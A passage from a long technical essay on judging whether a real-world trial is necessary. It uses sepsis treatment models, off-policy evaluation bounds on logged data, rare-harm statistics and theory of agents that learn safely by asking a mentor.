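All of these problems came up in the debate over the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at a hospital in Boston. The method sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, grouped doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into 25 combinations, and recommended one combination every four hours. It scored survival as 100 and death as −100.

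The team then estimated the policy's value from about 79,000 admissions at 128 other hospitals, giving more weight to records in which the doctors had done what the policy advised. The estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three members of the AI Clinician team, showed how unreliable both kinds of evidence can be. They tested their own policy on similar records, so their results don't measure how wrong the AI Clinician was. With one common estimator, a policy of never treating anyone seemed to outperform all the others, because the estimator used only the records of patients who had received neither treatment, and these patients were less ill to begin with.

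They also plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest where the two matched, as it had been for the AI Clinician. They got the same shape for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so a policy can look good on such a plot merely by recommending low doses.

The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the algorithm favored an option that doctors had almost never tried. Pessimism is meant to prevent this kind of error.

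The AI Clinician's designers took some precautions against it by excluding rarely observed choices. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to other critics, reports that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had taken it 5% of the time or less. These figures also give little information about how well the data cover whole sequences of actions.

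In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also argue that the AI Clinician couldn't have benefited from the same bias as the no-treatment policy, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician hadn't simply learned to withhold treatment, but not that the patients who happened to receive what it advised were typical. The reply also reports a simulation of patients under the doctors' own policy, in which the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in reality. The model was therefore accurate about the treatments doctors gave, but this check doesn't show whether it could predict what would happen if they gave different ones.

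The team never claimed to have settled that question. They said the system was nowhere near ready for use on patients and needed prospective testing first. The logs gave them a hypothesis, that many patients would do better with less fluid and more vasopressor, but could not replace a trial of it.

### Sepsis models in 2025 and 2026

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that newer methods may be more accurate than the AI Clinician, but that reliable benchmarks are still hard to establish because evaluations of the newer methods also depend on logs.

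In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question: when to add the drug vasopressin for patients already on another drug. They derived a rule from data on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients elsewhere. In hours when doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences. But under the rule, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin, while doctors gave it to 31%, so the rule differed from actual treatment for at least 56% of patients. The association with mortality also lost statistical significance when the model used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps.

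They also report a sensitivity measure called the E-value, which is the smallest hidden factor that could explain away the whole association. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

Kalimouttou and colleagues' result corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46. To explain this away, a hidden factor would need to be associated with both following the rule and surviving, each by a risk ratio of at least 1.46. The same calculation at the weaker end of the confidence interval gives about 1.27, which would be enough to remove the evidence of a benefit. Neither ratio is very high, given that the model didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. The researchers call for randomised trials before anybody uses the rule at the bedside.

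Good average results can also hide poor advice in the cases that matter most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested another model on the records of 6,928 patients. The model scored 2.97 points better than the doctors overall, but 2.98 points worse among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. That deficit could have been due to chance, but the model did significantly worse relative to the doctors with these patients than with the rest.

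They then gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six complex written cases, for which a panel of experts had already rated every treatment. Without the model, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw the model's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Always following that recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time, but the physicians often adjusted poor advice into something better. The experiment showed what doctors do with flawed advice, which the hospital records couldn't show, without putting a patient at risk.

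## When bounds from logged data make a trial unnecessary

Unlike the sepsis records, some logs can replace a trial, if they cover the actions in question and no hidden factor influenced the choices. A developer can then estimate how well a new policy would do, with a margin of error. If that margin is narrow enough, the developer doesn't need a trial to learn whether the policy is better on average.

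### Reweighting the records

Suppose the warehouse agent has tossed a coin every night to choose between minus 20 and minus 18 degrees. Each night it received a reward between 0 and 1, which was higher when the warehouse used less electricity and the food kept better. The owner wants to know the average reward of a policy that always chooses minus 18.

Let $x$ be the situation, $a$ the action and $r$ the reward. The logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a\mid x)$, and the target policy takes it with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$. The target policy's average reward is

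$$V = E_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,E[r\mid x,a]\Big].$$

The log doesn't give this average directly, because its actions came from $\mu$. But one can multiply and divide each term by $\mu(a\mid x)$ without changing the total:

$$V = E_x\Big[\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,E[r\mid x,a]\Big].$$

This is an average over actions that the logging policy takes, and the log is a sample of those. With $n$ records, the estimate is therefore

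$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Statisticians call this method importance sampling, and they call $w_i$ the importance weight. A night at minus 18 has a weight of $1/0.5 = 2$, so it counts twice, to make up for a night when the coin landed the other way. A night at minus 20 has a weight of 0. If two nights at minus 18 earned 0.6 and 0.8, and two nights at minus 20 earned 0.3 and 0.5, the estimate is $(1.2 + 1.6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.7$.

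When a record contains a sequence of decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step.

### The margin of error

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin. Let $b$ be the largest value that a weighted reward $w_i r_i$ can take. For any $s > 0$, a standard lemma limits how far one weighted reward can stray from its mean:

$$E\big[e^{s(w_i r_i - V)}\big] \le e^{s^2b^2/8}.$$

If the records are independent, these factors multiply. A non-negative quantity exceeds $k$ times its own mean with a probability of at most $1/k$, so the chance that the estimate is too high by $t$ or more satisfies

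$$P(\hat V - V \ge t) \le e^{-snt}\,e^{ns^2b^2/8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s = 4t/b^2$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2/b^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable chance of error $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the one-sided bound. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$V \ge \hat V - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 records and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.039. The margin then depends on how often the logging policy did what the target policy would do.

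| Chance that a record matches the target policy | Largest weight | Matching records expected in 1,000 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 500 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 50 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 2 at each of ten steps | 1,024 | 1 | 40 |

A margin of 0.08 can settle many questions, but a margin of 1.9 is useless because the reward has to lie between 0 and 1. In the ten-step case, only about one record in 1,024 is usable, so a log of 1,000 records has a 38% chance of containing none.

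The 1.9 figure does overstate the problem. If the logging policy chose the action 2% of the time in every situation, the owner can average the results from the 20 matching nights, which gives a margin of 0.27, though that is still too wide for most decisions. Self-normalised importance weighting extends this average to weights that vary, by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) develops confidence bounds for this method.

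### Very large weights

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible value and ignores how much the weighted rewards actually vary. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses their sample variance $S^2$:

$$V \ge \hat V - \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The empirical Bernstein bound divides $b$ by roughly $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so $b$ matters less as the log grows. Suppose the logging policy chose the action 2% of the time and the reward was always close to 0.7. With 10,000 records, Hoeffding's margin is 0.61 and the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.18.

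Over long sequences, $b$ can be so large that this isn't enough. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore cap every weighted return at a threshold $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the real one, and $c$ replaces $b$ in the formula. Lowering $c$ narrows the margin but removes more of the real reward from the average. Thomas and his colleagues use a twentieth of the records to choose $c$ and calculate the bound from the rest, because the guarantee holds only if $c$ doesn't depend on the records used for the bound. Their method also works when several logging policies produced the records, as happens when a company updates its software.

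"High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation" used 100,000 simulated runs of a car that has to climb out of a valley to test a lower bound that caps large weighted returns. The return had to lie between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion, so Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about minus 5.8 million, and the uncapped empirical Bernstein bound was about minus 130,000. With capping, the bound was 0.154.

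Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on advertising, using a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With data from 2 million visitors under the old policy, the method gave a lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's average, just above the old policy's average. With 5 million visitors, the lower bound rose to 0.0803. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could have collected 2 million records in a week or two.

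If clicks are roughly independent, a direct trial of the new policy on about 6,000 visitors would usually have been enough. Using 2 million old records instead makes sense when the records already exist and a trial could hurt somebody. The simulator also guaranteed that the logging probabilities were correct and that nothing hidden influenced the choice of advertisement, which real logs don't guarantee.

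### The three verdicts

Suppose the owner knows that the warehouse's current policy earns 0.60 a night and wants to use the 1,000 coin-toss records to find out whether always choosing minus 18 would earn more. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side gives a margin of 0.09.

| Estimate for the new policy | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.81 | Adopt it without a trial to learn its average value |
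| 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.57 | Not worth trying |
| 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.72 | Necessity remains open |

If the whole interval lies above 0.60, a developer who runs a trial to find out whether the new policy is better on average fails the necessity test, because they could already have answered that question from the log. If the current policy's 0.60 is itself an estimate, the new policy's lower bound has to exceed the upper end of the current policy's range. The developer can also reduce the one-sided chance of error from 5% to 0.1% with a modest increase in the margin, from about 0.08 to 0.12.

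If the whole interval lies below 0.60, a trial is very unlikely to justify adopting the policy, so it would provide almost no useful information. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) calculates both upper and lower bounds for policies that nobody has run. When the log is missing some of a policy's actions, importance sampling in effect gives those actions a reward of 0. Thomas and colleagues prove that this can only make the estimate too low on average, so the lower bound remains valid. But an upper bound calculated from the same estimate may not be valid, and could make an untried action look worthless.

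The owner can avoid this by applying the method to the shortfall, $1-r$, instead of the reward. Subtracting a lower bound on the average shortfall from 1 gives an upper bound on the average reward that is valid even when actions are missing from the log. If the log has no record of the action, the bounds are 0 and 1, which correctly leaves the question open.

Even when the interval includes 0.60, a trial may be unnecessary, because the engineer or a simulator may be able to answer the question. The interval also limits what a trial could be worth. If it runs from 0.54 to 0.72, even perfect information would gain the owner at most 0.12 a night. If it runs from 0.58 to 0.61, the gain is at most 0.01 a night, which even a small risk of spoiled food would outweigh.

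Steier calls off-policy evaluation "a natural deployment gate" and proposes a similar comparison. If the interval for the new policy's value is narrow and lies above the logging policy's value, the data support deployment. If it is wide or overlaps that value, the developer should collect more data or keep the old policy. Collecting more data doesn't always require trying the new policy, because the old one may produce useful records if it sometimes takes the same actions. Steier also points out that evaluating one policy only requires data that cover what that policy would do. A log may therefore be good enough to judge a particular policy even if it is too limited to find the best one.

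### Rare harm

A policy can be better on average and still cause an occasional disaster. Suppose always choosing minus 18 ruins a roomful of food once in 10,000 nights. If a ruined night scores 0 instead of 0.7, the average falls by 0.00007, which is too small to detect with a margin of 0.08. Scoring the loss at its true size doesn't help, because if a ruined room costs 1,000 times as much as the best night can save, rewards range over about 1,000 instead of 1, and the margin grows to about 77.

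Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if it has at most a chosen probability of returning a policy whose average performance is below a chosen level. This use of "safe" can be misleading, because a policy whose average performance is above that level could still injure somebody.

To put a limit on rare harm, one has to count how often the action has been taken without causing any. If the true rate of harm is $p$ and the uses are independent, the chance of $n$ uses without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

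$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. To show that harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 comparable uses with no cases of harm. With one case, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the developer needs about 47,000 uses. The figure of 29 real failures needed to check a world model came from the same formula.

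The log needs 30,000 uses of the action itself, so if the logging policy chose it 2% of the time, the log has to contain 1.5 million records. The developer can count a use only if somebody would have noticed and recorded the harm. And 30,000 nights in one building provide little evidence about a danger that depends on the type of compressor, because every night tested the same compressor.

The rule of three limits real trials as well. A thousand harmless nights show only that the rate of harm is probably below 3 in 1,000, so a developer can't justify a trial of that size as a way to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A trial of 30,000 nights could show that, but if the real rate were 1 in 1,000, the trial would cause about 30 accidents unless someone stopped it early.

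### Predicting a single outcome

An average can also hide harm to some people. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate prediction intervals, which are meant to contain an individual result, such as one patient's, instead of the average over all patients. They set the width of these intervals using conformal prediction, which checks how far off a model's predictions were on data kept out of its training.

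This method is for results that build up over a long time. It adds the rewards recorded over a few steps to a learned model's prediction of the rest. In tests on artificial data and a simulated car, its intervals were more reliable than those of standard methods. But its guarantee is for large amounts of data, and it weakens if the model or the importance weights are wrong.

Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, offer a guarantee for limited data, but only for single decisions. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the log yields an interval that will contain at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of future results. The method works as follows:

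1. Keep each record with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The remaining records look as if the target policy had produced them.
2. Use some of these records to predict a range of rewards for each situation.
3. Widen the range until few enough of the other records fall outside it.

The intervals were meant to cover 80% of results. In 1,000 simulations, each with 2,000 records, they did so in most cases, while an earlier method generally fell short because it relied on an incorrect model of the rewards. However, step 1 discards data. If the logging policy took the action 2% of the time, only about 20 of 1,000 records would remain.

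An 80% interval can leave out a fifth of all results, and the accidents may be among them. To cover all but 1 in 10,000 results, $\epsilon$ must be 0.0001. If $M$ records remain for step 3 and $(1-\epsilon)^M$ is greater than $\delta$, the method returns an infinitely wide interval. The rule of three has the same condition, so at 95% confidence the developer again needs about 30,000 records.

### Choosing among many policies

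All these guarantees apply only to a policy chosen without looking at the records used to test it. Thomas and colleagues show that if a developer tests two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can be as high as 10%. With 20 bad policies and independent errors, it is 64%. So a developer who searches thousands of policies and reports the best lower bound has given very little evidence that the chosen policy is good.

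One solution is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of policies. For 1,000 policies and the coin-toss log, this widens the one-sided margin from 0.08 to 0.14. That is a fairly small increase, but the developer has to count every policy, including the abandoned ones.

Thomas and colleagues instead split the data. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the records to search for one promising candidate and tests only that candidate on the rest. It then returns either the candidate or "no solution found". In the warehouse, the final test would use 800 records, and its margin would be 0.09 however many policies the search had considered. But the search would have only 200 records, so it might pick a poor candidate.

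This protection works only once. If the candidate fails and the developer finds another and tests it on the same 800 records, the original problem returns. A judge should therefore ask how many policies the developer considered and how often they used the test data.

### Misleading bounds

Hoeffding's inequality gives wide margins because it assumes little beyond independent records and a known range. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use approximations that assume a normal distribution. These give narrower intervals but can be badly wrong when the log is small.

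In the ten-step example, 38% of logs with 1,000 records contain no record that matches the target policy. Every weighted reward in such a log is 0, so the estimate is 0 with no variation, and the normal approximation gives an interval from 0 to 0. If the policy really earns 0.7, "95%" intervals computed this way would miss that value at least 38% of the time, and in those cases the owner would reject a good policy as not worth trying.

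Thomas and colleagues compared three kinds of lower bound on artificial data with a few very large values. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, their strict bound was never wrong. A bound from Student's t-test, which assumes normality, had an error rate that approached the permitted 5% as the samples grew. A bound from bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times to see how much the average varies, had an error rate near 5% at every sample size. They warn that both the t-test and the bootstrap can exceed the permitted rate on other data. Wang and colleagues found that their approximate intervals could be too optimistic with about 200 recorded sequences or fewer, but that the error rate fell to an acceptable level with more data.

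The importance weights can also be wrong, because developers often have to estimate the logging policy's probabilities. Suppose the agent chose minus 18 half the time, but the owner believes it did so 40% of the time. Each matching night then gets a weight of 2.5 instead of 2. A policy that earns 0.58 would appear to earn 0.725, with a lower bound of 0.63. The owner would adopt it, even though the current policy earns more, at 0.60.

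Averaging the weights would have caught this mistake. The average should be about 1 if the probabilities are right and coverage is complete, but here it is 1.25. An average well below 1 suggests that the log lacks some of the target policy's actions, or that it happens to be missing a few rare records with very large weights. A judge can ask for the average without understanding the rest of the method, though an average near 1 doesn't prove that every weight is right.

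Hidden confounding and changed conditions are harder to detect because they can shift the interval without widening it. Steier recommends widening the interval with a sensitivity bound to account for hidden confounding.

### Adding synthetic data

When few records match the target policy, a developer may want to fill the gaps with runs from a learned model. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) found that methods using such a model need far less data than importance sampling alone. But estimates directly from the model can be biased if the model is wrong, so the paper also proposes a version that combines the model with importance weights.

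Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, correct the synthetic runs with real ones. In simplified form, their estimate of a policy's average return is

$$\text{average synthetic return} + \text{average of (reweighted real return} - \text{synthetic return)},$$

where each pair in the second term begins in the same situation. Badithela and colleagues corrected simulated robot tests in much the same way. The difference is that here the real runs come from another policy, so they need importance weights.

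They compared this method, which they call DR-PPI, with importance sampling alone and with adding synthetic runs to the log. Three tests used simulators. For the fourth, they used hospital records of patients who had received lower potassium doses to predict the results of higher doses, then checked the prediction against patients who had received the higher doses. The table shows the widths of the 95% intervals, with bootstrapping for the first two methods.

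| Test | Importance sampling alone | Synthetic runs simply added | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | 1,982 | 50, missed the true value | 1,918 |
| Simulated sepsis | 1.48 | 0.007, missed the true value | 1.19 |
| Running robot | 272 | 142, missed the true value | 282 |
| Potassium treatment | 1.09 | 0.007, missed the true value | 1.19 |

Simply adding the synthetic runs gave the narrowest interval every time, but that interval was always wrong. A developer who presented one of these intervals could seem to have excellent evidence that no trial was needed. The DR-PPI intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated tests, but they were narrower than those from importance sampling only for stock control and sepsis, by 3% and 20% respectively. Mandyam and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement elsewhere to the robot simulator's lack of randomness and to a poor model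 of the potassium patients. The correction still depends on reweighted real records, so synthetic data can't make up for a log with hardly any relevant records.

A second method in *PERRY* estimates the value of a policy from a particular starting situation. For potassium, its interval was 0.13 wide, compared with 1.00 for an earlier method. Across problems, its intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of repeated tests. Each test was repeated only 25 or 50 times, so 92% could be consistent with the intended 95%.

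Both methods need accurate logging probabilities. In the stock-control problem, the logging policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 0.09 each. When the researchers changed ten of these probabilities by 0.01, the intervals missed the true value more often.

Mandyam and colleagues suggest calculating intervals with both importance sampling and DR-PPI and using the narrower one, but they leave a rigorous rule to future work. Choosing after seeing both intervals is another form of selection, so if each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chosen one could miss it up to 10% of the time. A developer can avoid this by choosing the method beforehand or by calculating both intervals at 97.5% confidence.

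## What an agent can learn by asking instead of trying

When no log covers an action, somebody may still know what to do. A small body of theory examines how much an agent can learn by asking such a person, and what the person has to know for this to work.

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that observes its state at each of $T$ time steps and decides whether to ask a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in that state before the agent acts. The agent learns only from these demonstrations, not from its rewards, and nobody resets it after a mistake. It may never meet exactly the same state twice, so it can't ask about every state once and memorise the answers.

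The agent has two goals. The first is low regret against the mentor. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, over separate runs of $T$ steps from the same starting state. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent gets no credit under this measure for acting as well as possible once it is in Hell. The second goal is self-sufficiency, meaning the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero as $T$ grows. An agent that always asks has no regret but never becomes self-sufficient.

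### Carrying advice over to similar situations

To ask less often, the agent has to reuse old advice in new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works between similar states, and call the assumption local generalisation. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. Then there is some number $L$ such that, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

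$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The two terms on the left compare what happens in state $s$ under fresh advice for $s$ and under advice the mentor gave for $s'$. Suppose the warehouse engineer chose minus 19 on an evening when it was 20 degrees outside, and the agent copies her on an evening when it is 21. If $L$ is 0.001 per degree, the old advice is at most 0.1 percentage points more likely to end in ruin than new advice.

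The assumption fails if danger jumps and the description of the state doesn't reflect it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly at 3 millimetres, a good description would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart because their risks differ. The agent doesn't have to know $L$ or construct that description itself, but it does need to measure exactly how far its current state is from earlier ones it asked about. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains an open problem.

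Local generalisation is necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks less and less often can, in the worst case, be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One such class might be "minus 18 if it is colder outside than some cut-off, and minus 20 otherwise". Each answer narrows down the cut-off. Even then, an adversary could keep choosing evenings with temperatures closer and closer to the cut-off, so the agent never stopped making mistakes. For classes like this one, the proof therefore requires some randomness in the states.

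### Three reductions

The proof adapts an ordinary learning algorithm in three steps, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The numbers below are for a million time steps and states that differ along a single dimension, such as the outside temperature.

1. *Fewer answers.* Suppose an algorithm that hears the mentor's choice after every step makes at most $d$ mistakes in predicting those choices, however long it runs. Now let the agent ask at random, on average $k$ times, and learn only from those answers. For each mistake it hears about, it makes about $T/k$ in all, so its expected number of mistakes is at most $dT/k$. With $k = T^{3/4}$, this comes to about 32,000 questions and at most $32d$ mistakes.

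2. *Smaller mistakes.* Before acting, the agent finds the nearest state in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If that state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks and copies the answer. Otherwise it goes ahead. A wrong action is then still one that the mentor chose in a very similar state, so it adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe. With $\varepsilon = T^{-1/2} = 0.001$, all the mistakes together add at most about $0.032Ld$. If the states lie on a line of length 1, there is room for only about 1,000 points more than 0.001 apart, so this check costs roughly 1,000 further questions per action, plus one for each wrong prediction it catches.

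3. *From safety to reward.* The agent never looks at its rewards, so it would behave in the same way whatever counted as a catastrophe. The bound from step 2 therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation, including definitions that count moving to a worse state than the mentor would have reached. The regret can be split into the loss from reaching worse states and the loss from choosing worse actions in them. Plaut and colleagues show that the total is at most $T+1$ times the bound from step 2, which is about $32{,}000Ld$.

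The final theorem is that the agent's shortfall against the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time, even when errors can't be undone.

### The price of many dimensions

If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, both bounds grow as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The table ignores constants, so it shows only how quickly the bounds get worse.

| Dimensions | Bound after a million steps | Share of all steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
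|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

This happens because the agent has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. With points a tenth apart, covering a line of length one takes about 10 points, a unit square takes 100, and a ten-dimensional unit cube takes ten billion. A warehouse agent with ten relevant sensor readings could still be asking for help with about half its decisions after making a million, so it would hardly be self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

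A developer could reasonably cite these figures against relying on a mentor for everything an agent learns, but they do little to justify running one particular trial without asking. A robot about to wash an unfamiliar jumper at 60 degrees needs the answer to one question, not half a million. Plaut and colleagues expect that an agent that began with recorded data would need to ask far fewer questions, since it could save them for situations the data doesn't cover.

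### Other kinds of mentor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes different assumptions about the mentor, which it calls an advisor, and obtains different guarantees. The agent can let the advisor act in its place and watch what the advisor does. The paper assumes that the advisor never does lasting damage and has at least a small probability of choosing the best long-term action in every state. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre, and where every action is safe, it can even choose at random. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis about the world and the advisor that the agent hasn't ruled out. It learns which of these safe actions is best, so it can end up outperforming the advisor.

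For a planning horizon of a million steps, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations is about 32, ignoring constants. But those constants depend on the number of hypotheses, and a hundred times as many hypotheses make the bound at least a thousand times larger. The proof requires a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the agent specifies a policy and the helper provides a record of what happens when something or somebody follows it, without recommending anything. For a large class of problems, regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ and the amount of recorded experience the agent requests as $\log T$. Plaut and colleagues point out in the earlier paper that both can still grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case, depending on how bad an irreversible action can be. For the necessity test,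 the source of the records matters more than their number, because an accurate simulator can produce them without a real trial, whereas somebody who follows the policy in the real world is carrying out the trial in the agent's place.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes the least about the mentor, only that the mentor's policy belongs to a countable, possibly infinite set. The agent considers the most probable world models that together cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It hands over to the mentor at random moments when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better, and whenever every option has a worst case of zero.

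This agent probably never causes an unprecedented event unless the mentor has caused it first. To see why, take an event that has never happened, such as a blackout at the warehouse. One of the agent's models matches the true world exactly, except that all reward stops forever after a blackout. Until a blackout happens, the two models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the gloomier one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent includes it in the worst case, and any action that causes a blackout scores zero. Let $w$ be the initial probability of the true model and $c$ the plausibility of the gloomy version relative to it. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is then at most

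$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

If $c$ and $w$ are both 0.01, a value of 99.9999% for $\beta$ gives a bound of 1%, while 99% gives no protection. Nobody has to define the event in advance, which is a great advantage when the worst accidents are ones nobody has thought of. But once the mentor has caused a blackout by mistake, the theorem no longer limits the risk of the agent causing another.

| Method | What the helper must do | What the agent achieves | Main limit |
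|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for demonstrations | Follow a learnable policy that carries over to similar states | Nearly the mentor's reward, with ever rarer questions | Many dimensions |
| Delegative learning | Avoid lasting damage and sometimes act optimally | Nearly the best possible reward | Finite lists of states, actions and hypotheses |
| Active roll-outs | Report the results of policies the agent names | Slowly growing regret in many problems | No useful bound in the worst case |
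| Pessimism | Follow any policy in a countable set | At least the mentor's performance in the long run, and probably no unprecedented events | Intractable in general, with no deadline for matching the mentor |

Cohen and Hutter also compare the agent with the mentor only from whatever situation the agent has reached, so their performance result would hold even if the agent had fallen into Hell. They need a separate safety result to rule that out.

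Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent that allows for the possibility of a very large loss, $-K$, and lets a mentor take over when the best result it can expect falls below a threshold. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves that a learned approximation of this agent makes the same decision about handing over if the ideal agent's expected result is further from the threshold than $(K+1)b$ plus any planning error, where $b$ limits the error in the learned predictions. A larger imagined loss therefore requires more accurate predictions to keep the same margin. With $K = 99$ and $b = 0.01$, $(K+1)b$ is already 1, as large as the best result the agent could get.

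### A mentor worth copying

These theorems show that a learning agent doesn't always have to try everything for itself. But their assumptions about the mentor may not hold in a given case, so they don't show that any particular trial was unnecessary.

The mentor has to be competent, since the agent may not learn to do any better. In "Heaven or Hell", an agent whose mentor wrongly chooses Hell will also choose Hell and have zero regret. Low regret therefore means only that the agent did about as well as its mentor. If the engineer's policy earns 0.6 a night and a better one would earn 0.8, the theorem of Plaut and colleagues guarantees the owner 0.6, while Kosoy's guarantees 0.8 only if the engineer already makes the better choice sometimes.

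Most of these models also limit the mentor to showing what they would do, which may not answer the developer's question. Demonstrations, like logs, contain no information about the results of actions nobody took. If an engineer keeps the fish at minus 20 every night, the agent can't learn from watching her whether minus 18 would have been safe, but she could tell the agent if she knows. So a judge should ask what a person could have explained, as well as what they would have done.

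The wording of the agent's question can also affect safety. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident may still fail to recognise a plan that leads to one. Asking "What would you do here?" is safer than asking "May I do this?", because the mentor can answer the first question without understanding the agent's plan.

Finally, the mentor in these models always answers before the agent has to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor. Even when help will come, the agent may have to behave safely until it arrives.

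### Where the mentor's knowledge came from

One objection is that asking still relies on trials that other people made earlier. The engineer may know when fish spoils only because somebody once ruined a roomful of it.

People often learned what they know from past accidents, which is a reason to ask them. The fish that spoiled years ago is lost whether or not the agent asks, and the necessity test counts only the harm that a new trial would add. Suppose a thousand warehouses of the same design each run the one-room trial, with a 10% chance of losing food worth 400. Their total expected loss is 40,000. If one warehouse runs the trial and tells the rest, the expected loss is 40. Some of what people know never required an accident, because they worked it out from physics or noticed a problem before it did any damage. Kosoy observes that for any task people can already do, the necessary prior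 knowledge exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm.

The objection does show that someone has to be the first to try something. No theorem about mentors lets a mentor answer a question that nobody has ever answered, so a developer working at the limits of human knowledge may be right that only a trial can answer it.

### When nobody knows

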